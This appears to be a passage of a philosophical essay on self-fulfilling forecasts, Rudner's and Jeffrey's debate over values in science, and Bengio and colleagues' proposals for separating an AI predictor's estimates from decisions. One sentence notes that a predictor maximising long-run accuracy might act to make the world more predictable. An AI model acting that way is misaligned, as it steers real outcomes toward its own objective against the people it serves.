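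The newspaper can't use the evidence to choose between the two forecasts. Wanting to be accurate doesn't help either, since both have an average Brier score of 0.32. That motive would be harmful if the cinema's chance of staying open without contributions were 0.05. Forecasting 0.05 would then have an average score of 0.095, much better than 0.32. A forecaster who cared only about her score would print 0.05, and the cinema would probably close.

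Bengio and colleagues recognised this problem in their 2025 proposal. A predictor that aimed for the greatest possible long-run accuracy might act to make the world more predictable. Even one without that aim could end up choosing between self-fulfilling prophecies. One of their remedies is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. That question has only one answer, but the answer may be wrong once it is published. Suppose the campaign would have a 0.4 chance of success if the newspaper printed nothing. If the newspaper then printed 0.4, residents would keep their money and the real chance would be 0.2.

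Their 2026 paper gives a more useful answer. The predictor should say what would happen if each possible forecast came out, and something else should choose which one to release. A forecast q is consistent with its own effects if

q = P(success, given that the forecast q is published)

In the cinema example, 0.2 and 0.8 both satisfy this condition, but sometimes no forecast does. Suppose the chance of a traffic jam on a bridge is 0.8, but falls to 0.2 when the forecast chance is above 0.5, because drivers then avoid the bridge. The best forecast is 0.5, which is still wrong by 0.3. In such cases, Bengio and colleagues suggest releasing the forecast that comes closest to being right.

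This keeps prediction separate from preference by treating publication as an action. The newspaper can predict the effects of printing 0.2 and of printing 0.8, then print 0.8 because the town wants its cinema. Wanting the cinema doesn't justify printing 0.95, because the real chance would still be 0.8. It is harder for someone to consider what would follow from each of two private beliefs and then adopt the one she prefers. In the few cases where the evidence allows two beliefs, Antill may be right that a preference can help to choose between them. A complete ban on preferences would leave those cases undecided.

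### Deciding when the evidence is good enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that even ordinary scientific conclusions depend on values:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide whether it is strong enough.
3. How strong it should be depends on how bad it would be to make a mistake.
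4. So scientists have to make value judgements in order to do science.

Rudner compared the claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. We should demand much stronger evidence about the drug. In general, if wrongly accepting a claim costs A and wrongly rejecting it costs R, accepting it has the lower expected cost when its probability is above

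A / (A + R)

If wrongly accepting the buckles is four times as bad as wrongly rejecting them, the probability threshold for accepting them is 0.8. If wrongly declaring the drug safe is 999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold is 0.999. An inspector who is 95% sure of each claim should therefore accept the buckles and reject the drug.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, instead of accepting or rejecting it, and let other people decide what to do about it. He pointed out that a single verdict couldn't suit everyone, because a doctor deciding whether to give a vaccine to a child needs to be more certain that it is safe than a vet deciding whether to give it to a monkey. A scientist who announced only that the vaccine was safe might give at least one of them the wrong advice, whereas each could apply a different threshold to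 a reported probability of 0.99.

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.99 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.99, and so must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. But a scientist can be 99% confident of something without accepting a claim about her own confidence, just as she can be hot without accepting a claim about her temperature. Jeffrey's position therefore seems to survive the objection.

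A complete separation is harder to defend when we look at how scientists get their probabilities. They have to decide how much data to collect, when to stop calculating and how to classify unclear cases. Suppose one of the analyst's four late reports reached her manager at 5:20 on a Friday, when the deadline was 5:00. If she counts it as late, three of her seven reports were on time, or 43%. If she counts it as on time, the figure is 57%, and working alone looks better than the extension. She could report both figures, but a large study may involve thousands of such decisions, and nobody could report the result of every combination.

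Some of these decisions can reasonably depend on what is at stake. If her manager will lose a customer unless the report arrives by 5:00, it makes sense to count the 5:20 report as late. High stakes can also justify checking twenty old reports instead of seven, but she should be willing to check the other thirteen whatever the first seven showed.

Bengio and colleagues divide the work much as Jeffrey suggested. Their predictor estimates how likely an answer is to cause harm, and the surrounding system withholds the answer if that estimate is above a chosen threshold. They recommend a larger safety margin when the estimate may be inaccurate. This lets people be careful about a danger without exaggerating its probability.

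The analyst can use her values in the same limited way. She can use them to choose 5:00 on Friday as the time to ask about, to decide how many old reports are worth checking, and to set the chance of success she needs before turning down the extension. But her estimate should be the same as if she had wanted the extension.
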